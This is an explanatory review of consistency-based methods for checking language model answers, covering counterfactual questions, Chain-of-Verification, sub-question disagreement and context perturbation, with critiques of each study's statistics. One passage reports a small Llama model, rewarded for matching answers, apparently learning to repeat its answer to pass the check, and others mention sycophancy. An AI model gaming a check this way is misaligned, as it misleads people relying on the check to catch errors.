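1. **Answer the target question.** A shop sold 40 televisions. A quarter were smart TVs, an eighth were analogue and the rest were OLED. How many were OLED? Phi-4 answered 25.
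2. **Change a condition and answer again.** Phi-4 supposed that a promotion had sold five more smart TVs while the total stayed at 40. It answered 20.
3. **Undo the change and answer again.** Phi-4 cancelled the promotion and answered 25.

The answer passes if the first and third replies match. The method needs no answer key, and the model writes both changes itself, guided by a few worked examples.

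Lin and colleagues argue that a match suggests the model can reason about changed conditions, because the third answer depends on the second. But in the television example, Phi-4 reached its third answer by repeating the original calculation and never used the 20. Once a model has correctly undone the change, the third question is the same as the target question, except that the first answer is already in the context. The second answer could therefore be wrong without affecting the result.

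The check can also fail when the target answer is right. Phi-4 correctly worked out that a tube contained 14 bouncy balls, given that a child had 62 toys in all. It then changed the total to 70 and answered 22. To undo the change, it wrote a third question that restored the total to 62 but mistakenly reduced the number of stuffed animals from 8 to 6, so it answered 16 instead of 14.

Wrong answers can also pass this check. One question asked for a man's age but said to answer 0 unless he was at least 63 years older than Sydney. He was only five years older, so the correct answer was 0, but a small Llama model gave his age, 55, in both the first and third steps. The researchers had rewarded this model for matching answers and deliberately trained it for longer than usual, and it had apparently learned to repeat its answer. When this is a concern, they suggest running the steps separately,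 without showing the model its first answer.

To compare the check with accuracy, Lin and colleagues asked each question twice and scored only answers that matched. They tested six small models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families on three sets of questions:

| Questions | Result | The researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: school word problems | Most models were accurate more often than they were consistent | Models had memorised answers or shortcuts |
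| CruxEval: inputs and outputs of short programs | Models were generally consistent more often than they were accurate | Memorisation had played a smaller part |
| MATH: competition problems | Both rates were low for every model | The problems were too hard for these models |

Memorisation is a plausible explanation for the GSM8K results, since the problems have been public since 2021. But a model that reasons well and is bad at writing the third question would produce the same pattern. The scoring could also produce it by treating the same number written in two ways as a mismatch. Instructions affected the results too: on a problem about sunscreen, one Qwen model gave the right first answer but failed the check when its instructions included worked examples, and passed when they didn't. To show that memorisation was responsible, the researchers would need to compare GSM8K with new problems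 of the same kind and difficulty.

The CruxEval result is a reason for caution in using the check on single answers. If a model is consistent on more questions than it answers correctly, some of its consistent answers are presumably wrong.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the check leads to more correct answers. They had each model repeat the three steps until the first and third answers matched, which took about four attempts on average. On GSM8K problems with an added condition, this gave higher accuracy than asking directly or providing worked examples. It also helped most models when the added detail was irrelevant, but the Qwen models did better when asked directly, unless the researchers removed the worked examples. On the original GSM8K problems, the check added little or nothing to the benefit of worked examples. On altered CruxEval questions, it helped the Llama models but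 made some others less accurate.

These tests measured whether the target answer was correct, but the researchers didn't compare their method with asking the question four times and taking the most common answer. The gains may therefore come entirely from repetition rather than the changed conditions.

With an answer key, evaluators can mark a model's replies about changed conditions directly. One measure of this kind, from *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (2024), counts how often a model misjudges whether a cause was necessary in a particular case, meaning that the effect would not have happened without it. A model with a coherent but false account of the cause would do badly on this measure.

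### Ranking what helps and hinders a cause

An older test covers how strongly different circumstances affect a causal link. In the earlier example of a full glass bottle in a freezer, a tight cap makes a crack more likely, while taking the bottle out after ten minutes makes it less likely. In *Nuance Matters*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2024) gave 21 models a cause, an effect, one circumstance that strengthened the link and one that weakened it. Each model wrote two milder and two stronger versions of each circumstance, then had to rank all ten circumstances from the one that weakened the link most to the one that strengthened it most.

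The researchers called the match between the two orders causal epistemic consistency. One of their measures was Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of items in two rankings:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and random ranking gives about 0. GPT-4o scored 0.64 over all ten circumstances, which means it put 82% of pairs in the same order both times. Most of that score came from telling helpful circumstances from harmful ones, which it did consistently for 96% of pairs. It kept the same order for only 66% of pairs when both circumstances were helpful and 61% when both were harmful, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked strength more consistently, with 81% for helpful pairs and 72% for harmful pairs, but was worse at separating helpful from harmful circumstances.

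All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The study measured only agreement, and nobody checked whether the circumstances really had the effects that the models intended. The causes and effects came from an existing dataset, so there was no target answer to check either. The results still suggest that a user should ask whether a circumstance makes an outcome more or less likely, and put less weight on a model's ranking of several circumstances that work in the same direction.

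### Restating and reversing a causal claim

Allein and colleagues tested a simpler kind of follow-up. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, 276 pairs of causes and effects from online arguments about climate change. The models filled in the steps between each cause and effect, producing more than 16,000 chains. The researchers then split the chains into single links and asked each model about its own links in four ways:

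| Form | Example | Reply that fits the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Does heavy rain cause flooding? | Yes |
| Passive | Is flooding caused by heavy rain? | Yes |
| Active, reversed | Does flooding cause heavy rain? | No |
| Passive, reversed | Is heavy rain caused by flooding? | No |

The models accepted most of their own links in the active form and about half of the reversed links. Two measures of disagreement between the active and passive wordings, both on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.09 to 0.24 for the original links and from 0.25 to 0.51 for the reversed ones. Allein and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on the order in which the cause and effect appear in the question.

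If a model says that A causes B and also that B causes A, that isn't strong evidence of a mistake, because some causes and effects reinforce each other. Melting ice, for example, leaves a darker surface that absorbs more heat, which melts more ice. A reversed question is more useful when the effect clearly can't produce its cause, as when an earthquake makes a building collapse. Even then, the question tests only the direction of the link, not whether the link exists.

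The researchers drew conclusions about causal reasoning from how well the models agreed with themselves. A comparison with human judges did little to establish which chains were correct. Ten students assessed 36 of o1's chains, with four students judging each. By majority vote, they accepted 27, but the models' verdicts differed from the students' on 18 of the 36. The students also agreed with each other barely more often than they would by chance. One reason the models and students disagreed may be that the models' verdicts required every link to fail when reversed, which would rule out any chain with a real feedback loop.

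### Evidence that causal links work better

None of these studies compared causal follow-ups with other linked questions about the same target answers, and no study published as of late 2026 appears to have done so. The nearest comparison is in Feng's *Counterfactual Probing for Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2025). Feng's method creates false variants of a statement and measures the model's confidence in the original and each variant. If the model is almost as confident in the variants as in the original, it may not have learned the fact.

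The variants come in four types. Factual ones change a name or another key detail, others change a date or a number, and "logical" ones introduce a faulty inference or a false cause, such as "Wet streets cause rain". With all four types, the method reached an F1 score of 0.816, where F1 combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. Resampling scored 0.786. Feng then removed one type at a time:

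| Type removed | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|
| Factual | 0.042 |
| Dates and times | 0.018 |
| Logical, including causal | 0.018 |
| Numbers | 0.012 |

Unlike most of the work on causal consistency, this study measured whether a check finds incorrect statements. Its results don't suggest that causal variants are especially useful, but they are weak evidence either way. The logical type mixes causal errors with other kinds, and the three test sets had only 50 to 200 items each, so a few statements could account for a difference of 0.018. The method also differs from asking linked questions, because it measures confidence in false statements rather than comparing answers.

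*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) marks models' claims about direct causes against published causal diagrams, but doesn't compare related answers with each other. It treats each pair of variables separately, so a model could claim that A causes B, B causes C and C causes A without any penalty for the loop. The diagrams are also disputable as an answer key, because experts choose how much detail to include, and some of the claims marked wrong may be defensible.

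A fair comparison of causal and non-causal follow-ups would ask the same number of each about target answers already known to be right or wrong. Causal questions would be better if they produced a larger gap between the agreement rates for right and wrong answers. Until someone measures that gap, the argument for preferring them depends on how tightly a particular causal claim constrains the other answers.

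## Asking the questions alone and in context

A user can ask the related questions in the same conversation as the original question or in separate sessions. Using the same conversation is convenient because the model already has the details it needs. But a model that can see its earlier answer tends to stay consistent with it, even if that answer is wrong. Agreement within one conversation is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate sessions.

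### How a visible answer affects the reply

A language model writes its reply one word or word fragment at a time, each based on all the text so far, including its own earlier answers. In the text it learned from, people who have just given an answer usually go on to support it, so the model is more likely to write a reply that fits its earlier answer than one that contradicts it.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* by asking models each question twice and either showing or hiding the first answer the second time. Most of their results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, which had to choose between two latitudes for a city. The second prompt let the model change its answer and included advice, attributed to a fictitious second model, that agreed with the first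 answer, disagreed with it or was blank. Averaged over the three kinds of advice, Gemma changed 32.5% of its answers when it couldn't see them and 13.1% when it could. When the advice was blank, it never changed an answer it could see.

The visible answer added no information about the city, but showing it to Gemma raised the probability the model gave to that answer by about 0.21. Simple copying doesn't explain this increase. In an easier task, picking the even number out of two, the researchers replaced Gemma's answer with the wrong one, and the model changed it 74.5% of the time. But Gemma always got that task right, so the experiment doesn't show that it would change a plausible wrong answer. The effect of showing the answer disappeared when the prompt attributed it to another model. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones.

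These experiments repeated the target question. A linked question needs a different reply, so the model can't just repeat its earlier answer, but it can still work out a reply consistent with that answer.

This could weaken the check considerably. In the earlier Bayes example, with invented agreement rates of 90% for correct answers and 40% for wrong ones, agreement raised the probability of a correct answer from 70% to 84%. If asking in context raised the two rates to 98% and 80%, agreement would raise the probability only to 74%, and the check would flag 20% of the wrong answers instead of 60%. A mismatch would be stronger evidence of an error, however, lowering the probability to 19% rather than 28%, because few correct answers would fail the check.

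Questionnaires show that a model's answers can agree for reasons unrelated to correctness. *CAPE* (2025) gave seven models a personality test, which has no right answers, and found that their answers were generally more consistent when they could see their earlier ones. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models how they intended to behave and then gave them tasks that tested it. When the questions and tasks were in the same conversation, stated intentions and behaviour correlated at about 0.40 on three of the four tasks, roughly as they do in people. When they were in separate sessions, the correlation collapsed for most models, most sharply for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's opinions.

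### How one mistake leads to another

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" before explaining. If that first word was wrong, the explanation usually contained an invented fact to support it. For example, GPT-4 answered that 10733 was not prime because it equalled 3 × 3577. When asked in a new session whether 10733 is divisible by 3, it correctly answered that it is not.

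The researchers called this hallucination snowballing. They measured it with 500 questions about prime numbers, 500 about US senators and 500 about whether a series of flights connected two cities. ChatGPT answered 40% correctly and GPT-4 only 17%. The researchers then took the false claim from each wrong explanation and asked the same model about it in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

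The related follow-up questions, asked alone, exposed mistakes that the models had defended in context. But the figures don't show how well such a check would work. Every claim the researchers tested was false, so a model that answered "no" to everything would have scored 100%, and nobody measured how often the models rejected true claims. Rejecting a claim also undermines the explanation more than the answer, since a number that isn't divisible by 3 may still have other divisors.

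Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the errors. The models got every senator question right, along with at least 90% of the prime questions and at least 70% of the flight questions. But 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a claim that it would reject in a separate session. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, which makes a hasty "Yes" or "No" less likely but also means an early mistake can affect more text.

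Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 such reasoning models by giving them a failed attempt at a problem, telling them to check it and asking for a new solution. They chose problems that strong open models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The table gives accuracy on 21 problems from a 2025 university mathematics competition for school pupils:

| Model | No earlier attempt in view | One wrong attempt in view |
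|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 85% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59% | 21% |

The strongest models lost little or nothing, so results from older or smaller models probably overstate the problem for today's best ones. The open models generally did worse even when told that the attempt was wrong. In a number puzzle, new solutions were closer in structure to the failed attempt than solutions written from scratch were.

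Many of the failed attempts came from other models, so a preference for its own answers can't be the only thing that leads a model towards a mistake. This seems to conflict with the finding that Gemma was unaffected by answers attributed to another source. The results may differ because Gemma received only a letter, a or b, while these models received a full line of reasoning that they could follow.

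Cheng and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate when it repeatedly revised its work with the previous attempt in view. It became more accurate when it solved each problem several times independently and took the most common answer.

Mistakes also cluster within a single long answer. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked successive claims by models from the Qwen3 family. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model still made fewer mistakes overall. After a true claim, its next claim was false 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest model.

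Some of this clustering may arise because neighbouring claims concern the same obscure detail. Chakrabarti tried to separate this cause from the influence of earlier text by using a stronger model to steer the word choices between a false claim and the next claim. This prevented 21% to 60% of the false claims that would otherwise have followed, so the earlier text seems to contribute. Later false claims were also harder to detect by resampling. A score that rises when sampled answers differ in meaning was about a third lower for them than for the first false claim in a run.

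A model that rechecks its own work in the same context often confirms it. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that such rechecks by reasoning models seldom led to a correction. A low correction rate isn't necessarily a failure, because a recheck of a correct step should confirm it.

### Chain-of-Verification

In 2023, researchers at Meta and ETH Zürich turned the idea of asking questions separately into a method for improving answers. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used the same model for four steps:

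1. **Draft an answer.** Asked for politicians born in New York, ChatGPT produced a list that included Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg.
2. **Write checking questions.** One was "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. **Answer the questions.** ChatGPT replied that Clinton was born in Chicago and Bloomberg in Boston.
4. **Revise the draft.** The new list left both of them out.

The researchers tried several versions of the third step. In the joint version, the model wrote and answered the questions in a single prompt that included the draft. The two-step version left out the draft but still put all the questions in one prompt. The factored version asked each question in a separate prompt. The last version added another prompt for each question to compare the reply with the draft.

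They tested these versions with Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. The model answered 56 questions about people of a given profession born in a given city and 55 questions based on Wikipedia categories, and it also wrote a set of biographies. An automatic fact-checker scored the biographies by the percentage of their facts it could support.

| Version | Draft in view? | Correct share of names, by birthplace | Correct share of items, by category | Supported facts in biographies |
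|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint | Yes | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | No | 36% | 21% | not tested |
| Factored | No | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Factored, with separate comparison | Only when comparing | not tested | not tested | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft helped on every task, as the researchers expected. But the joint version, which leaves the draft in view, also beat the unchecked answer every time, so asking questions in context still removed some mistakes. Putting each question in its own prompt made little further difference, with slightly worse results than the two-step version on birthplaces and slightly better ones on categories. On this evidence, hiding the draft matters more than separating the questions.

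The improvement came largely from shorter answers. Without a check, the average birthplace list had 0.59 correct names and 2.95 wrong ones. The two-step check reduced these to 0.38 and 0.68, or 36% fewer correct names and 77% fewer wrong ones. The joint check reduced correct names by 31% and wrong ones by 67%. With either check, the loss of correct names is acceptable for a user who mainly wants to avoid errors.

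Dhuliawala and colleagues also point out that only about 17% of the names in the unchecked lists were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. Recalling people who were born in a city is harder than recalling where a particular person was born, and a correct answer about a person's birthplace often shows that the name should not be on the list. The comparison therefore supports choosing easier linked questions, but it provides little evidence about whether the model should see its draft when answering them.

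On the category lists, the wording of the questions made a difference only when each question had its own prompt. In that case, 22% of the items were correct with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. When the prompt included the draft, 15% were correct with either wording. A yes-or-no question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" contains the answer that the user wants to check, so asking it in a new session does not completely hide that answer from the model. The researchers also noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim in a yes-or-no question whether it was right or wrong.

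Comparing the replies with the draft can introduce new errors. The researchers illustrate the comparison with a draft that mentions the American annexation of Texas in 1845 and a checking question about when Texas seceded from Mexico. They treat the reply "1836" as an inconsistency. But both dates are right, because Texas declared independence in 1836 and joined the United States nine years later.

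### Mistakes that come back in a fresh session

A new session removes the influence of the earlier answer, but the model's knowledge stays the same. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) criticizes Chain-of-Verification for this reason, noting that without outside information the method may confirm a wrong answer.

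In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when small open models answer questions about medical images. When a model had to judge its own wrong answer in a fresh session, it accepted the answer 71% of the time on average. When the researchers hid the wrong answer and asked the question again, the model gave the same or a compatible answer in 79% of cases, so a user who took the repeated answer as confirmation would have missed about four in five mistakes.

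The models were also more likely to accept their own mistakes than those of other models, even though the prompt did not say who had written the answer. Depending on the model, the odds were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. Hiding an answer's source is evidently not enough to prevent this, perhaps because whatever led a model to give an answer will usually lead it to accept that answer later. These figures probably overstate the problem for most questions, because the models did worse on medical images than on everyday ones.

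Jin and colleagues had more success with a linked question. They had the model answer again without seeing its first answer, and if the two answers differed, they turned the difference into a question about a visible detail. For example, if one answer placed a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, the question could be which lung the shadow is in. The model then answered this question from the image in another session, without seeing either earlier answer, and a fixed rule turned its reply into a verdict.

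This check withdrew 2,809 (23.9%) of the wrong answers that the models had accepted and 1,064 (12.1%) of the correct ones. About 73% of the withdrawn answers were wrong, so failing the check was informative. Passing it was much less informative, since these figures imply that 57% of the accepted answers were wrong before the check and 54% of the remaining ones were wrong after it.

A fresh session may not help much on some tasks. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and asked models to find them. The model that had written the material scored an F1 of 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one. The difference was not statistically significant, and it is hard to interpret because only the reviewer in the original session could see what the user had asked for. One review by the original model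 and one by another model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model, although the second model may simply have been a better reviewer.

### Taking a different route to the answer

Madhwal and colleagues check an answer by having the model answer the question a second way. If the two answers differ, the system replies "I don't know", which they call disagreement-based abstention.

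For the earlier question about which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital, the direct method is simply to ask it. The alternative is to work through the three sub-questions, with the answer to each one filled into the next:

1. Which countries were the founding members of the European Union?
2. What are the capitals of [the countries from step 1]?
3. Which is the northernmost of [the cities from step 2]?

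Suppose the model's direct answer is Copenhagen. In the method the paper calls Assistive, the model receives all three sub-questions in one prompt and answers them in a single reply, so the question about the northernmost city is already in the prompt when it lists the countries. In the Incremental method, a program sends each sub-question in a separate prompt. If the model lists the six countries that founded the European Economic Community, the next question is about the capitals of those six. The third question is which of the six cities is furthest north, with no mention of the European Union, and the model answers Berlin. A final prompt gives the model the original question and the chain of replies, with an instruction to answer based only on the chain.

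Berlin doesn't match Copenhagen, so the system abstains. The mismatch may have arisen because the model took "founding member" in two senses, rather than because it lacked a fact, but either way the user learns that the direct answer needs checking.

Neither method gives the model its direct answer, so the model can't produce agreement by justifying that answer. The model is given its earlier intermediate replies, though, and a mistake in one of them affects all the later steps. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered a direct question about a trilogy by the author of a 2002 science fiction novel. When it worked through the sub-questions, it picked the wrong novel, which led to the wrong author and trilogy, so the check would have rejected the correct direct answer.

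### Results with nine models

Madhwal and colleagues tested nine models on 1,433 questions from six datasets, all of which required several facts. They first measured whether answering in steps made the models more accurate. Averaged over the six datasets, with each counting equally, the results for three of the models were:

| Model | Direct accuracy | Change with one prompt | Change with one question at a time |
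|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | +10 points | +7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | +12 points | +11 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 73% | 0 points | −4 points |

The largest gain for any model on a single dataset was nearly 30 points. The researchers conclude that the strongest models have already learned to break a question down, so giving them the steps no longer helps. Differences in the prompts may also have contributed. The direct prompt asked for a one-line answer without visible reasoning, which is less of a handicap for GPT-5.1, because it can reason privately first, than for models that can't. The one-prompt method also included worked examples, which the direct method lacked.

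For checking answers, the important result is how well disagreement detected mistakes. The researchers compared it with two simpler methods. One showed the model its answer and asked whether it was sure. The other told the model that it could say "I don't know" and gave it 15 examples, four of which did so. The table shows GPT-5.1's results, with F1 first and AUROC second:

| Dataset | "Are you sure?" | Option to say "I don't know" | Disagreement, one prompt | Disagreement, one at a time |
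|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 0.47 / 0.66 | 0.43 / 0.64 | 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.56 / 0.72 |
| CRAG | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.70 | 0.53 / 0.67 | 0.49 / 0.65 |
| FRAMES | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.24 / 0.56 | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.66 / 0.77 |
| HotpotQA | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.75 |
| Mintaka | 0.42 / 0.66 | 0.31 / 0.60 | 0.43 / 0.65 | 0.48 / 0.68 |
| MuSiQue | 0.38 / 0.61 | 0.27 / 0.57 | 0.66 / 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.68 |

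Disagreement worked better than asking the model whether it was sure on most datasets, and clearly better on Bamboogle, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. On CRAG, GPT-5.1 often reached the same wrong answer both ways, and asking whether it was sure worked better. Abstaining if either check failed raised F1 on CRAG to 0.75. As with Chain-of-Verification, asking the sub-questions separately had no consistent advantage. Asking them in one prompt gave the higher AUROC on four datasets, and asking them one at a time did so on two.

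F1 overstates how well the method worked for weaker models. Qwen3-8B got 88% of the Bamboogle questions wrong, so a system that abstained on every question would have had an F1 of about 0.94. The one-prompt disagreement check scored 0.93, but its AUROC of 0.82 shows that, unlike a system that always abstains, it could distinguish correct from incorrect answers. Averaged over the six datasets, the one-prompt check had an AUROC of 0.79 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.75 for Qwen3-8B and 0.73 for GPT-5.1. The AUROCs for asking "Are you sure?" were 0.65, 0.68 and 0.67 for the same models.

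The method also caught far more mistakes than resampling, in which the researchers sampled seven direct answers and abstained unless at least four matched. On the four datasets where they tried this with GPT-5.1, resampling caught 5% to 18% of the wrong answers, while the one-prompt method caught 32% to 63%. The comparison somewhat favours the one-prompt method because the matching rule was lenient. Requiring six or seven matching answers would have caught more mistakes and rejected more correct answers, but the paper doesn't report results for a stricter rule.

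When the direct answer and the answer from the sub-questions disagreed, the sub-question answer was no more reliable. With GPT-5.1 answering the sub-questions in one prompt, both answers were wrong in 67% of the disagreements, only the direct answer was right in 18%, and only the sub-question answer was right in 15%. A mismatch is therefore a reason to look the answer up rather than switch to the other one.

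Some mismatches may come from an ambiguous question. GPT-5.1 gave two different areas for the most populous city in Punjab, 159 and 1,772 square kilometres, which the researchers attribute to inconsistent knowledge. The larger figure was for Lahore, in the Pakistani province of Punjab. India also has a state called Punjab, whose largest city is Ludhiana, so the direct answer of 159 may have been about a different city.

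### The correlation and the reliability multiplier

The paper makes two claims about agreement that sound stronger than these results. One is that accuracy and consistency have a correlation of up to 0.98. Each data point in that correlation is one model's overall performance on one dataset. GPT-5.1, for example, answered 86% of the Mintaka questions correctly and reached the same answer by both routes on 94% of them. Mistral 7B, a much weaker model, scored 13% and 14% on MuSiQue. Strong models on easy questions score high on both measures and weak models on hard questions score low on both, which is enough to produce a high correlation. The correlation therefore does not show that, when one model answers one set of questions, the answers that agree are more likely to be correct.

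The other claim rests on what the researchers call the reliability multiplier:

$$\text{reliability multiplier} = \frac{\text{correct direct answers that agree with the second route}}{\text{correct direct answers that disagree with it}}$$

For GPT-5.1 on Mintaka, with the one-prompt method, the multiplier was 42. That sounds like overwhelming evidence in favour of an answer that passes. The paper's accuracy, precision and recall figures imply approximately these counts for the 298 questions:

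| | Routes agree | Routes disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer correct | 251 | 6 | 257 |
| Direct answer wrong | 28 | 13 | 41 |
| Total | 279 | 19 | 298 |

The multiplier is 251 divided by 6. But of the 279 answers that passed, 251 were correct, so agreement raised the probability of a correct answer only from 86% to 90%. The check missed 28 of the 41 wrong answers, or 68%.

The multiplier is high because nearly all of the answers agreed, and it leaves out the wrong answers. If 40 of the 41 wrong answers had also agreed, the multiplier would still have been 42, but a passing answer would have been no more likely to be correct than any other. The likelihood ratio from the Bayes example includes the wrong answers. Here, 98% of correct answers and 68% of wrong ones agreed, so agreement multiplied the odds of correctness by only 1.4.

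Disagreement was much more informative than agreement. Only 6 of the 19 answers that failed the check were correct, so failing lowered the probability that an answer was correct from 86% to 32%. The 32% figure is imprecise because so few answers failed, but it supports using the method to decide when to abstain, though not treating agreement as confirmation.

The same problem appears when comparing datasets. GPT-5.1's multiplier was 42 on Mintaka and only 9.4 on HotpotQA, but the check separated right answers from wrong ones better on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.65 on Mintaka. The researchers also use the multiplier to argue that agreement is a stronger signal in more capable models, but Llama 3.3 70B had a higher average AUROC than GPT-5.1 despite having lower multipliers on all six datasets.

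### Who writes the sub-questions

The method depends on a sound breakdown of the target question into sub-questions, which Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted for this study. The researchers checked the questions by hand and dropped 55 of the original 1,488 because the wording was unclear, the answer could change over time, or the sub-questions did not lead to the right answer.

Ordinary users don't have sub-questions that someone has already verified. They can write their own or ask a model to do it, but a bad breakdown will make correct answers fail the check. For instance, if the first sub-question asked for the current members of the European Union, the chain would lead to Helsinki however well the model knew geography. The researchers acknowledge that weaker models often can't produce reliable breakdowns, and they did not test the method with unchecked ones, so its accuracy in everyday use is unknown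 and probably lower than in these results.

A user can read the sub-questions before sending them and judge whether correct replies would settle the target question. This takes some knowledge of the subject, though usually less than answering the target question does. It also adds at least one call to the model for the one-prompt method, and one for every sub-question when the user asks them separately.

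## Testing whether the answer survives a change of context

A user can also test an answer by repeating the target question with other text in front of it. Suppose a model has correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia. The user could start a fresh session and put neutral context before the question, such as a remark about how governments choose capital cities. This has no bearing on the answer, so the answer should stay the same. The user could instead add misleading context, such as a conversation in which several people all name Sydney, to push the model toward that wrong answer.

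Neutral context gives a model no reason to change its answer, so a change suggests that the answer was never firm. A change after misleading context is harder to interpret, because the context does provide a reason, though a bad one. A model that switches from Canberra to Sydney may have learned little about Australia, or it may have learned the capital well but give too much weight to other people's claims.

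### Adding a sentence that should not matter

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, turned the neutral test into a score called Cross-Contextual Consistency, or C3. For each question, GPT-4.1 wrote short sentences on the same topic that neither supported nor contradicted any answer. One word problem was to find the difference between Buckingham Palace's 317 visitors one day and 295 the day before, and the added sentence mentioned tourists visiting an ancient castle at the weekend. For a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, taken from a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA, the added sentence said that artists can release an EP in any year of their careers.

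The model answers the question 30 times as it stands and 30 times with added sentences. A small language model then judges which replies give the same answer, and the score compares the two sets:

$$C3 = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(W_0 + W_1 - 2B)$$

Here $W_0$ is the share of matching pairs among replies to the plain question, $W_1$ is the share among replies to the question with an added sentence, and $B$ is the share when one reply comes from each set. The part in brackets is the square of the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of how far apart two samples are. Long replies are rarely identical, so a similarity score between 0 and 1 can replace the yes-or-no match.

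Suppose all 30 replies to the plain palace question are 22, which is correct. With an added sentence, 15 replies are 22 and 15 are 23. Then $W_0$ is 1, $W_1$ is about 0.48 and $B$ is 0.5, so C3 is 0.76. If every reply with an added sentence were 23, $W_1$ would be 1, $B$ would be 0 and C3 would be 0.

If a model invents a different EP every time, with or without an added sentence, then $W_0$, $W_1$ and $B$ are all 0 and C3 is 1. A model that names the right EP 60 times also scores 1. This happens because C3 measures how much the added sentences change the pattern of answers, and they can't change it much when the model is purely guessing.

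The reported results are hard to reconcile with this. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, got very few SimpleQA questions right, and judging by its resampling scores, its repeated answers usually differed. Under the formula, most of its C3 scores should have been high. But their calibration error was only 0.049, so their average must have been nearly as low as the model's accuracy. Wu and colleagues may not have scaled the distance the way they describe.

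They also tried a simpler score, $B$ alone. Guesswork then scores close to 0, as it should. Its AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.813, compared with 0.823 for C3, so a user trying the method loses little by choosing the simpler score. However, $B$ also falls when replies vary for reasons unrelated to the added sentence, which makes it partly a resampling score.

### Comparing neutral context with resampling

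Wu and colleagues tested 16 models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released in 2025 or earlier. Averaged over these models, C3 had a higher AUROC than resampling on all six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | C3 | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | arithmetic word problems | 0.917 | 0.861 |
| FActScore | short biographies | 0.873 | 0.858 |
| HumanEval | writing code | 0.847 | 0.812 |
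| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 0.823 | 0.792 |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday reasoning | 0.722 | 0.643 |
| MMLU statistics | school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 |

The advantage ranges from 1.5 points on biographies to 7.9 on everyday reasoning. On school statistics, neither method does much better than guessing. Adding sentences did not expose the models' errors on a cluster of those questions, because the wrong answers stayed the same.

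C3 did better on average, but on SimpleQA resampling did better than C3 for five of the 16 models, including GPT-4.1 (0.762 against 0.742), and equally well for one.

The two methods may also have used different numbers of replies. C3 uses 60 for each question, but Wu and colleagues don't report how many the resampling score used. If it used 30, C3 had twice as many. Their measurements settled after about 20 replies, so the extra replies may have made little difference. Comparing the methods with 60 replies each would answer the question.

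The definition of a correct answer probably makes both methods look better than they are. A question counted as answered correctly if at least half of the model's replies were right. Meeting that condition requires a fair number of matching replies, whereas wrong replies can all differ. The scores therefore show whether a model usually gets a question right, and are less informative about the single answer a user sees.

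The third method in the comparison, rewording the question, scored below resampling on every benchmark, which conflicts with the earlier finding in *SAC3* that rewording detects more errors. The rewording figures also look unreliable. On SVAMP, the AUROC for rewording is exactly 0.020 lower than for resampling for each of the 16 models, and the calibration error is exactly 0.015 higher each time. Separate measurements would not differ by the same amount for all 16 models. This pattern and the mismatch between the formula and the scores are together a reason to treat the advantage of C3 as provisional until someone else reproduces it.

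The topic of the added sentences seems to matter little. When Wu and colleagues replaced them with random snippets of web text on SimpleQA, the AUROC was 0.801, still slightly above resampling. Sentences written by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave an AUROC of 0.833. The model generated 6,000 of them in about half an hour on one graphics processor.

### How neutral text changes individual answers

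The method assumes that the added sentences are neutral. To check this, Wu and colleagues measured how adding a sentence to the statistics questions changed the number of correct replies from 26 models. The average change was close to zero, but that could also happen if the sentences helped with some questions and hurt with others.

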